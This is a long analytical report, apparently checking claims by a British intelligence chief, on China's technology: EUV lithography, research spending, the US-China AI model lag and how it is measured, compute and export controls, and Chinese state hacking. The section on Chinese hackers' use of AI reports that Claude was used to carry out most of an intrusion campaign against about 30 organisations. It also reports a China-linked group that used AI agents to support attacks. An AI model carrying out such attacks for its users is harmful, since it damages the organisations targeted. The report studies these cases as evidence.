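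Even the 15-watt figure may overstate how the prototype compares with ASML's light sources. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, Langdao appears to have measured the light where it is produced, whereas ASML measures it after mirrors have collected it and some has been lost. The figures come from Langdao itself, which did not switch the device on at the fair.

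*China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the light source is three to five years from mass production, with power and long-term stability the main obstacles. The history of Western sources suggests this is ambitious. The supplier Cymer's sources delivered up to 11 watts in early ASML machines in 2012, and 250-watt sources were not in mass production until six years later. Langdao has the advantage of knowing that the approach works. But the light source is only one part of the machine, which also needs extremely precise optics and wafer-moving stages. ASML buys hundreds of thousands of parts from more than 800 suppliers, and its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says China has a very long way to go.

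China is progressing faster with older equipment. In July 2026 it began making its own immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind of DUV. *China reportedly starts making homegrown DUV chipmaking tools* (Chen, 2026) called this a potential turning point, and *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) described a move towards limited commercial deployment. The research firm Bernstein, cited by Soha, expects Chinese suppliers to have 52% of China's market for wafer-making equipment by 2028, up from an estimated 28% in 2026. That market includes many machines besides lithography, so Chinese suppliers could reach that share without making any EUV machines.

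The West also depends on China, which refines most of the world's rare earths, the metals in the strong magnets that electric motors and many weapons need. This gives Beijing leverage over Western industry, but that leverage comes more from mining, processing and scale than from advanced science. China still hasn't solved the hardest problems in chipmaking. UA.News' *China raises research spending to 3.9 trillion yuan* reported that Beijing plans to step up work on bottlenecks in semiconductor manufacturing, industrial machinery and high-tech equipment.

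### China against America, and against America with its allies

Most of these rankings compare China with the United States alone, and including America's allies can change who is ahead. At purchasing power parity, China spends 102% as much on research as the United States. But the United States spends $1 trillion and the European Union $0.6 trillion, so together they spend far more than China. The remaining OECD countries bring the total to $2.3 trillion, more than twice what China spends.

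The table makes the same comparison for other measures. "With allies" means the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany, except in the spending row, where it means the whole OECD.

| Measure | China | US alone | US with allies | Does the leader change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D spending at PPP, 2024 (OECD) | Just over $1 trillion | About $1 trillion | $2.3 trillion | Yes, from China to the allies |
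| International (PCT) applications, 2025 (WIPO) | 73,718 | 52,617 | 141,996 | Yes, from China to the allies |
| Patent applications filed abroad, 2024 (WIPO) | 123,714 | 231,536 | 581,813 | No, China is behind both |
| All patent applications, 2025 (Xinhua) | 1.9 million | 0.49 million | 1.41 million | No, China is ahead of both |
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 (International Federation of Robotics) | 354,000 | 38,500 | About 130,000 | No, China is ahead of both |

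The allies together lead China in spending and international patents, which supports Keast-Butler's use of the word "stay". But no coalition could match China in chemistry papers or robot installations, because China accounts for more than half of the world total in each.

The OECD's combined lead in spending is also shrinking, though slowly. OECD spending grew by 2.6% after inflation in 2024, and China's grew by 8.2% in 2025. At those rates, China would match the whole OECD in about 15 years. This is a rough estimate, because the Chinese figure may include inflation and few countries keep up such growth for so long.

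The OECD is an imperfect stand-in for Keast-Butler's allies. It includes neutral Switzerland and leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The US NCSES's *Gross domestic expenditures on R&D and R&D intensity* (2026) drew on international data that lacked British spending for 2024, so nobody can calculate an up-to-date Five Eyes total from it.

Adding up national figures also assumes that the allies act together. Their companies compete, their governments often pay for the same research twice, and a discovery in South Korea does not automatically help an American factory. The West also needs cooperation to keep EUV lithography machines from China. Neither Britain nor the United States makes them, so the American restrictions work only while the Dutch government goes along.

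## How far ahead are the US and its allies in AI, and is the lead shrinking?

Most 2026 estimates of America's lead over China in AI models range from two to eight months, depending on what researchers test and when they start counting, and most of the estimates have fallen. America's lead in computing power, which determines how many copies of a model a country can run, is far larger and has been growing. The leading companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are American, so Britain shares the lead mostly as an ally.

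### How researchers measure a lag

Researchers usually measure the gap by giving a model a set of tests, looking back for the first rival model that did at least as well, and counting the days between the two releases.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed models, which users can reach only through a service the developer controls. He used an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026.

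By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because a lag of this kind grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. The leader's further progress doesn't affect it. The best closed model that day, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points, but Kimi's lag would have been the same if Fable 5.2 had scored 338.

The lag in one skill can differ a lot from the overall lag. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) uses a cyber security index from the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model on the index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with 160 points. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives scores of 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, and 162 for GPT-5.5, released in April. The best American models therefore passed GLM-5.3's level between those two releases, six to seven months before October.

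Under Raschka's rule, GLM-5.3 would have been compared with GPT-5.5, the first model to score at least as well, giving the shorter lag. Comparing it with the last model that scored lower would have given the longer lag. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through each side's scores and measure the distance between the lines. This removes the bias but can hide a sudden jump by either side.

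Barry also counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 had been out for at least a month. The lag at its release was probably five to six months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), implies a similar figure. It compares GLM-5.3's ability to build working attacks with that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier.

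### Is the lag shrinking?

Identifying a trend requires at least two measurements made by the same method, and few groups have published them. Those that have include two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

CAISI (2026) assigns each model an ability θ and each test task a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI fits θ and δ to the test results, which puts all the models on one scale even if some weren't given every test. A gap of 400 points on that scale means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task.

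In April 2026 CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. That gap is a fourteenfold difference in the odds of solving a task, so where GPT-5.5 has an even chance, DeepSeek's model would succeed about 7% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers only hacking ability. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from some a data analyst could do to some needing deep expertise, and on simulated computer networks that a model had to attack on its own. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network results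 as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

| Source and subject | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability, selected Chinese models | 130 days (DeepSeek-R1, January 2025) | 95 days (Kimi K3, July 2026), then 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026) |
| Epoch AI, general ability | 3 months (October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| CAISI, general ability | About 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026) | About 6 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026) |
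| AISI, cyber | 6 to 10 months (models from January to September 2025) | 4 to 7 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2) |

Three of the four lags shrank. The fourth, measured on Epoch AI's general index, was slightly larger than it had been seven months earlier (Edwards and Emberson, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, 2026). The drop in CAISI's estimate is the least certain, because CAISI changed its tests between assessments. The first set included abstract reasoning puzzles, on which DeepSeek's model scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) left the puzzles out, which may have helped the Chinese model.

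The trend also depends heavily on the starting point. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses a method much like Raschka's and finds a lag of nearly ten months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. A chart that begins with DeepSeek V3 therefore shows a collapse in the American lead. But DeepSeek released R1 one month later, and *How far behind are open models?* puts the smallest gap on record at about that time. The gap also grew after R1 in ratings from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. DeepSeek-R1 trailed the best American model by 5 points in February 2025, and the leading Chinese model trailed by 39 in March 2026, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026).

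Public evidence for a narrowing window in AI was much weaker when Keast-Butler gave her lecture on 27 May 2026 than it was in December. CAISI's latest public estimate of the gap was eight months, and two days after the lecture Epoch AI reported that the general gap had grown slightly. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro all came out after she spoke. AISI's evidence of a shrinking cyber lag was not yet public, though GCHQ could have seen it, since AISI is part of the same government and had been testing open-weight models since 2025.

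### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro is behind the frontier vary widely. Yaroslavvb estimated 2.2 months and CAISI estimated eight months, while DeepSeek's own test results implied about two.

Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. A developer can train a model on a public test's questions, deliberately or by accident, and can choose which results to publish. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding as somewhere between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 did no better than DeepSeek's model.

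*How far behind are open models?* checked this with 17 sets of tests, nine public and eight private. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public sets and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The lags of two or three months come mostly from public tests, so they probably understate the gap on unfamiliar work.

CAISI has a stake in the results because it is, by its own account, part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. Outsiders also can't check its private tests. But it chose its tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

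The arguments over Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026 were similar. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Artificial Analysis ranked only two American models above Kimi K3. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought it was at least four months behind and probably six. He noted that Moonshot had tested it at maximum effort, which uses far more computing than rivals usually spend on the same tests.

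The two governments then tested Kimi K3 together, and it does not seem to have caught up, at least in hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models took full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

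Cyber tests may soon become a poor guide to China's overall AI ability, though. Moonshot removed hacking-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, and The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported that the model scored 81% on the company's own cyber test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. A longer cyber lag could therefore reflect a Chinese company's caution rather than weaker AI.

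#### Models that nobody can buy

Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend software. CAISI had access and reported that, on a test of building attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57%, the publicly available Opus 4.8 scored 38%, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Comparing only public models would have missed about half of the American lead on that test. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, but no outside group has tested any.

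#### Open-weight and Chinese are different things

Raschka, Epoch AI and AISI compare open-weight models with closed ones. Their figures reflect China's position only because Chinese companies currently make the best open-weight models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when Amazon published its weights on 1 December 2026. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek stopped publishing their weights, the open-weight lag would soon be closer to six months than three, although China would be no weaker.

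Counting from the day a model's weights are published also overstates China's lag. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* on 23 October that Moonshot was already selling access to the model. The weights came out twelve days later, so the Chinese lag at that point was 52 days by Raschka's index, not 64.

#### Training on rivals' outputs

A developer can ask a rival's model a large number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. This saves the developer much of the cost of working out how to get good answers, and it doesn't require access to the rival's weights. American companies forbid distillation in their terms of service but have trouble telling it apart from heavy ordinary use.

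Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, The Decoder reported. China's embassy called the accusations "entirely unfounded". Mowshowitz thinks distillation is clearly part of the explanation for Kimi K3, but nowhere near all of it.

The only estimate of distillation's effect comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, whose figures Heffernan reports. The institute estimated that American developers train with about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It found a lead of about 6.5 months and attributed the difference to distillation. The calculation is fragile because anything else that helps a follower, such as published research or clever engineering, would also shrink the lead. If the estimate is even roughly right, a good part of China's recent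 progress depends on access to American models, and American companies could slow that progress by guarding their models better.

### What is a lead of three months worth?

AI models improved more per month in late 2026 than in early 2025. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks, compared with its early 2025 estimate of about seven months.

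If the follower reaches each level of ability L months after the leader, and the length of tasks they can complete doubles every D months, the leader can complete tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as the follower can.

| Lag (L) | Doubling time (D) | How many times longer the leader's tasks are |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 months | 2.0 |
| 3 months | 7 months | 1.3 |
| 3 months | 3.6 months | 1.8 |
| 7 months | 3.6 months | 3.8 |

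If the lag fell from seven months to three while the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, the calendar lead would have shrunk by more than half, but the leader could still manage tasks 1.8 times as long as the follower could, down from twice as long. The gap in hours would have grown. When the leader could manage one-hour tasks, a follower seven months behind could manage half-hour tasks. METR now puts the best public models at up to 27 hours, and a follower three months behind would manage about 15.

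The example assumes that the lag in task length is the same as the lag in general test scores. AISI's results suggest that open-weight models fall further behind on long tasks than on short ones. If so, three months understates the lag in task length. With a seven-month lag at today's pace, the leader's tasks would be nearly four times as long, and the American advantage would have almost doubled. The example also assumes that Chinese models are improving as fast as American ones. If they are improving faster, both the lag and the ratio will keep shrinking. A model that can do tasks twice as long also isn't necessarily twice as useful to a company or an army.

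Lyptus Research, which studies AI safety, measured how quickly AI models are improving at hacking and how far open models lag behind closed ones. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 for the length of tasks models can do, and a lag of 5.7 months for open models. The lag equals one doubling, so when the best closed models could do three-hour tasks, open ones could do tasks of about an hour and a half.

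Lyptus also found that when researchers raised the token limit for GPT-5.3 Codex, one of those closed models, from two million tokens (pieces of text) to ten million, the length of tasks it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Using five times the computing thus increased task length 3.4 times, a bigger gain than a three-month lead brings in the example above.

### Who has the computing power?

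Epoch AI estimates from customs records and chip production data that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The US received 60–63% of each year's new computing power from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the same research published in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter. China received 18% of the chips, but these were less powerful.

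Those figures leave out the chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up chips that China had bought, smuggled, made at home or rented abroad, and reached about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip from 2022. Epoch AI had put the world total at over 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), so China would have had access to nearly a fifth.

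ChinaTalk considers its number accurate only to within a factor of ten. A second method, which estimates how much computing China's AI services need, gave almost the same answer, but it depends heavily on a guess that 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment. The total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

### Export controls in 2025 and 2026

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* explains that the United States restricts sales of AI chips to China mainly to limit the AI that China can build. The rules date from 2022 and changed direction several times in 2025.

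In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. The administration said in July that it would grant licences, but Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended that month, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department issued rules for approving such sales case by case.

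The H200 decision could matter more than China's own chip production. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Measured by peak speed, an H200 counts as one H100, so those sales would more than double ChinaTalk's total for China. Sales had not reached that scale by June 2026. The US took 78% of the new computing power in the first half of the year, leaving 22% for China and all other countries combined.

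The controls cover chips that cross a border, but leave a large gap for chips rented remotely. ChinaTalk's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* pointed out in May 2026 that no rule capped how much computing Chinese customers could rent from data centres abroad, even on Nvidia's newest chips. Cloud providers do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, so ChinaTalk estimated that part of its total.

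### Can China make its own AI chips?

Huawei is China's main maker of AI chips, and its tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory available as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia also gets more computing power from each gigabyte, nearly three times as much as Huawei in 2026 and nine times as much in 2028. Together, these figures imply that Nvidia's lead in total computing power produced would halve, from roughly 200-fold in 2026 to 100-fold in 2028.

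Huawei also has to use older manufacturing processes, because China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. It hopes to get round this by stacking circuits vertically, but the first AI chip to use the technique is not due until 2030. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep training their models on Western chips when they can get them.

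One of China's largest AI data centres shows how much more electricity older chips need. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of 81,000 H100s and an electricity supply of 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The Decoder's global figures work out at about 0.7 kilowatts. The two sources may count electricity slightly differently, but that wouldn't explain a threefold difference. China can partly make up for its weaker chips with its plentiful electricity.

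### How a small lag fits with a large gap in computing

Training a leading model takes only a small part of a country's chips. ChinaTalk estimated that all of China's dedicated training would fit on about 128,000 H100-equivalents, less than 5% of the country's total. A country with a seventh of its rival's computing power can therefore produce a model nearly as good, especially if it can learn from the rival's published work and its models' answers.

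Running an AI model takes computing power for every user and every automated task. If Chinese and American models cost the same to run and both countries used the same share of their chips, America's 72% share of AI computing power, against China's 10%, would let it run about seven times as many copies. The ratio is probably higher for long automated tasks, because they need a lot of memory and the H100-equivalent measures only peak speed. According to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an Epoch AI index that includes memory rates one Nvidia GB300 chip as able to handle eight times as much of this work as an H200. When Epoch AI tested the GB300 with Kimi K3, the chip delivered about half of what the index predicted.

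Chinese developers have offset some of this by making models that are cheap to run. At list prices, one of AISI's long network attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Prices include profit, so they are only a rough guide to how many chips each model needs. The discount has shrunk as Chinese companies have built bigger models to keep up, and Kimi K3.1 Pro costs the same per token as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

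In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that China would probably match American models that year but that the United States would keep its advantage in total computing power. The prediction about models was too early. In December 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model, was still behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on hacking and programming tasks. The United States has kept its advantage in computing power, and spending suggests that it will for some time. According to Heffernan, Goldman Sachs expected the five largest American cloud companies to invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, and their main Chinese counterparts about $102 billion.

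## How strong is the evidence on China's cyber capabilities?

Keast-Butler said China was a tech superpower with "sophisticated cyber, intelligence and military capabilities". She gave little detail, but allied governments and security companies have published plenty about the cyber capabilities. They have described hackers working for the Chinese state who got into telephone networks, energy companies and government systems in several countries, and sometimes stayed for years. Much less is public about what such hackers have done to infrastructure in Britain, and the claim that China will use AI against that infrastructure is a forecast.

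The NCSC's Richard Horne made most of the official British case in three speeches in 2026, one before Keast-Butler's lecture and two after it.

### What Horne's numbers count

In April, at the CYBERUK conference in Glasgow, Horne said China's military and intelligence agencies had an "eye-watering level of sophistication" and called China "a peer competitor in cyberspace", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). He said the NCSC was handling about four nationally significant incidents a week, and that most now came "directly or indirectly" from states. Nationally significant incidents are those in the top three categories of a scale the NCSC shares with the police. Daily Maverick's *UK must brace for rise in state-backed cyberattacks, security chief says* (2026) reported that criminal threats such as ransomware, in which hackers lock an organisation's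 files and demand payment, were still the most common risk.

Horne gave a second figure in a lecture at RUSI on 17 June. He said that in a year the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure or the organisations that support it, and that it believed about 75% were linked to states. That makes roughly 150 state-linked incidents. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) gives the period as the year to May 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* (2026) and Professional Security (2026) both give June 2025 as the start. Computer Weekly (2026) gives the period as January to May 2026, which would make the rate more than twice as high, but this is probably a mistake because the same article refers to "the past year".

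Both figures cover all hostile states. Horne named China, Russia and Iran but gave no number for any of them, so China could account for most of the 150 or for a small part.

The figure of four a week also conflicts with later data. It comes from the year to August 2025, when the NCSC counted 204 nationally significant incidents, up from 89 the year before (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK*, 2025). In April 2026 Horne called the number "fairly steady" (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*, 2026). But in its next annual review, published on 3 November, the NCSC counted only 80 (Constantin, *NCSC annual review*, 2026) in the year to August 2026, or about 1.5 a week. At four a week, the count would have reached 80 in January and about 130 by the time Horne spoke.

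Incidents that needed the NCSC's help fell from 429 to 337, and the share that the agency rated nationally significant halved, from 48% to 24%. The worst attacks may have become rarer, or the agency may have changed how it rates them. Press reports on the review did not explain the drop.

Even a reliable count for China alone would be a poor measure of sophistication, because it would show only how often the NCSC finds Chinese intruders, and the most skilled ones are the hardest to find. It also wouldn't show what the intruders intended to do. Horne said in June that his teams were regularly stopping breaches "before their intent becomes clear", according to The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026).

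### The public cases

Better evidence comes from individual hacking campaigns. Attribution, the judgement of who was behind a hack, usually takes two steps. Investigators first group together intrusions that share tools, servers and habits. They then look for something that ties the group to a government, such as a leaked document, an intercepted message or a set of targets that mainly one state would care about. Governments often rely on secret intelligence for the second step, which makes that step harder for outsiders to check.

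Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group that broke into American communications, energy, transport and water systems. Microsoft and the Five Eyes cyber agencies tied it to the Chinese state in May 2023. In February 2024 American agencies, backed by their Five Eyes partners, judged that the group was preparing to disrupt those systems in a crisis or war. They noted that it had kept access to some networks for at least five years, and that its choice of victims and its behaviour made little sense as ordinary spying. The intrusions are well documented, but their purpose is inferred. The inference is reasonable, since a water company has few secrets that a foreign intelligence service would want.

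Horne called Volt Typhoon the "highest profile example" of hackers establishing footholds for use in a conflict. In the passage quoted in ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*, he said the victims were largely American and that Britain's infrastructure was also being targeted, but he didn't say by whom. The Record pointed out that British intelligence has been much more reluctant than Washington to disclose such intrusions, partly because publicity may help the intruders. The lack of a published British case is therefore weak evidence that none exists, but it leaves the public with only Horne's statement to rely on.

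Salt Typhoon is a spying campaign against telephone and internet companies. The FBI and the US cyber security agency CISA said in November 2024 that hackers affiliated with China had stolen customers' call records from several American companies and accessed the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. In an August 2025 advisory, agencies from 13 countries, including the NCSC, linked this activity to three named Chinese companies that they said supplied China's military and civilian intelligence services. The NCSC said at the time that it had seen a cluster of the activity in Britain, although NTD's *UK Spy Chief Warns of Narrowing Window* (2026) presents Salt Typhoon as something British officials first confirmed in 2026.

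Britain has also accused China of attacking British institutions. In March 2024 the government said it was "highly likely" that a Chinese state-affiliated group had broken into the Electoral Commission's systems, which held copies of the voting registers. It also said it was "almost certain" that another such group, APT31, had scouted British parliamentarians' email accounts. The government did not publish the intelligence behind these judgements.

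The evidence on i-Soon, a Chinese technology company, is unusually open because someone leaked a large set of its internal files in February 2024. The files included contracts with Chinese police and security agencies, as well as chats in which staff complained about low pay, so not everyone who hacks for the Chinese state is part of an elite. Britain sanctioned i-Soon and another Chinese technology company in December 2025. i-Soon attacked more than 80 government and private computer systems around the world, according to Новини.LIVE's *Росія та Китай посилять кібератаки за допомогою ШІ до 2028 року* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the NCSC's 2026 review.

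Новини.LIVE also reports the NCSC's view that China takes large amounts of information from Britain and other countries, and that this helps it train AI models and develop its own technology. Like Moore's example of vaccination records, this may help explain Keast-Butler's brief remark about China and data.

### Chinese hackers' use of AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Claude also produced false results, such as login details that did not work.

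Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group "with high confidence". It was well placed to describe the operation because it could see what the hackers had asked its model to do. It was less able to identify the hackers, and it published little of its evidence about who they were. Some security researchers complained that the report lacked the technical details needed to check it.

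The case is also weak evidence of China's technological strength, because the hackers used an American model. They would have had little reason to do so if they had an equally good Chinese one, since the American model's maker could monitor them and cut off their access. Chinese models have improved since the case in September 2025, but they were still months behind American models on hacking tests in 2026.

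A more recent campaign was larger. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026), the American security company CrowdStrike said that a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda had used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. The hackers may have got into far fewer of them, and CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks.

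### "Highly likely" and "best positioned"

The NCSC used stronger language about China in its 2026 annual review. A year earlier, it had called China a "highly sophisticated and capable threat actor", The Independent reported. It now called Chinese activity the most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge facing the UK. It added that China "highly likely has the intent and is best positioned" to use AI against critical national infrastructure and other strategic targets, according to The Standard (2026).

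British intelligence analysts give fixed meanings to words such as "highly likely". NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* says the agency uses a "probability yardstick" from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for analysts across government. The table gives the yardstick's ranges, except "highly unlikely" (10–20%), with examples from that May 2025 assessment and, for "highly likely", from the 2026 review.

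| Term | Chance | An NCSC judgement that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% or more | AI will keep making parts of hacking more effective and efficient |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | China has the intent to use AI against critical infrastructure |
| Likely | 55–75% | The release of capable open-source models makes it easier to build similar ones |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag |
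| Unlikely | 25–35% | Fully automated advanced attacks emerge by 2027 |
| Remote chance | 5% or less | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |

On this scale, the NCSC leaves a 10–20% chance that China does not have the intent. "Best positioned" is a ranking with no probability attached, and it would be true of a state with modest abilities if its rivals' were worse. The NCSC also does not estimate the chance of an attack in this sentence. If China means to act only in a war, that chance depends mainly on how likely the war is.

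News reports and commentators moved or dropped the qualifier. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) described China as "likely the best equipped", which applies the doubt to China's ranking instead of its intent. A consultant quoted by ITPro said that China "likely" has the intent, which lowers the chance on the yardstick from 80–90% to 55–75%. Horne's prepared speech included the line "We know that China highly likely has the intent", where "We know" sounds more certain than the judgement it introduces.

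In two other forecasts for 2028, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations, and that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British infrastructure. The second forecast doesn't mention China, and ransomware attacks are mostly the work of criminals. But the Straits Times put that forecast in its opening sentence, alongside the remark that China is best equipped for "such operations", so readers could easily have concluded that the NCSC expects China to carry out the ransomware attack.

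In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC judged that only highly capable states with enough investment, good training data and expertise could use AI to its full potential in advanced operations. This helps explain its ranking of China, which has more of all three than Russia or Iran. That advantage may not last, because the 2026 review includes a pessimistic scenario in which powerful AI tools reach inexperienced attackers by 2028, according to Новини.LIVE.

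### Old weaknesses

Horne qualified the November warning. He expected a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months, but said this was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". AI lets attackers find and exploit old weaknesses on a scale that was once unimaginable. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), the NCSC had not seen AI make a new class of attack possible in any real attack.

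The expected rise in cyberattacks had also not clearly begun. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching increase in exploitation. The NCSC expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they own their systems and can monitor and change them, but only if they invest in that work.

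Even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws for which a fix already existed. British incidents are therefore a weak test of Chinese sophistication, since a break-in through an old flaw may show more about the victim's maintenance than the intruder's skill. Skilled hackers, though, have no reason to use up a rare, undiscovered flaw where a known one will do. What they do once inside is better evidence of sophistication than how they got in, and Volt Typhoon stayed in some American networks for five years.

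The most sophisticated attackers don't necessarily do the most damage. In October 2025 a RUSI commentator said in RUSI's *Times Radio with John Pienaar* (2025) that cybercrime was having a bigger impact on Britain than China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, citing attacks on Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover. Constantin puts Jaguar Land Rover's direct costs at about £196 million. This comparison can understate the effect of spying, since a successful operation may cause no loss that shows up in the victim's accounts, but it explains why the NCSC spends so much effort on ordinary crime.

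### China's replies

The day after the review, China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded by accusing Britain of using "speculative language to smear China" without evidence, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). She said Britain had long politicised cyber security and was now citing hacking as a pretext for suppressing China's AI development. She also called for new rules on AI and cyber security under the United Nations.

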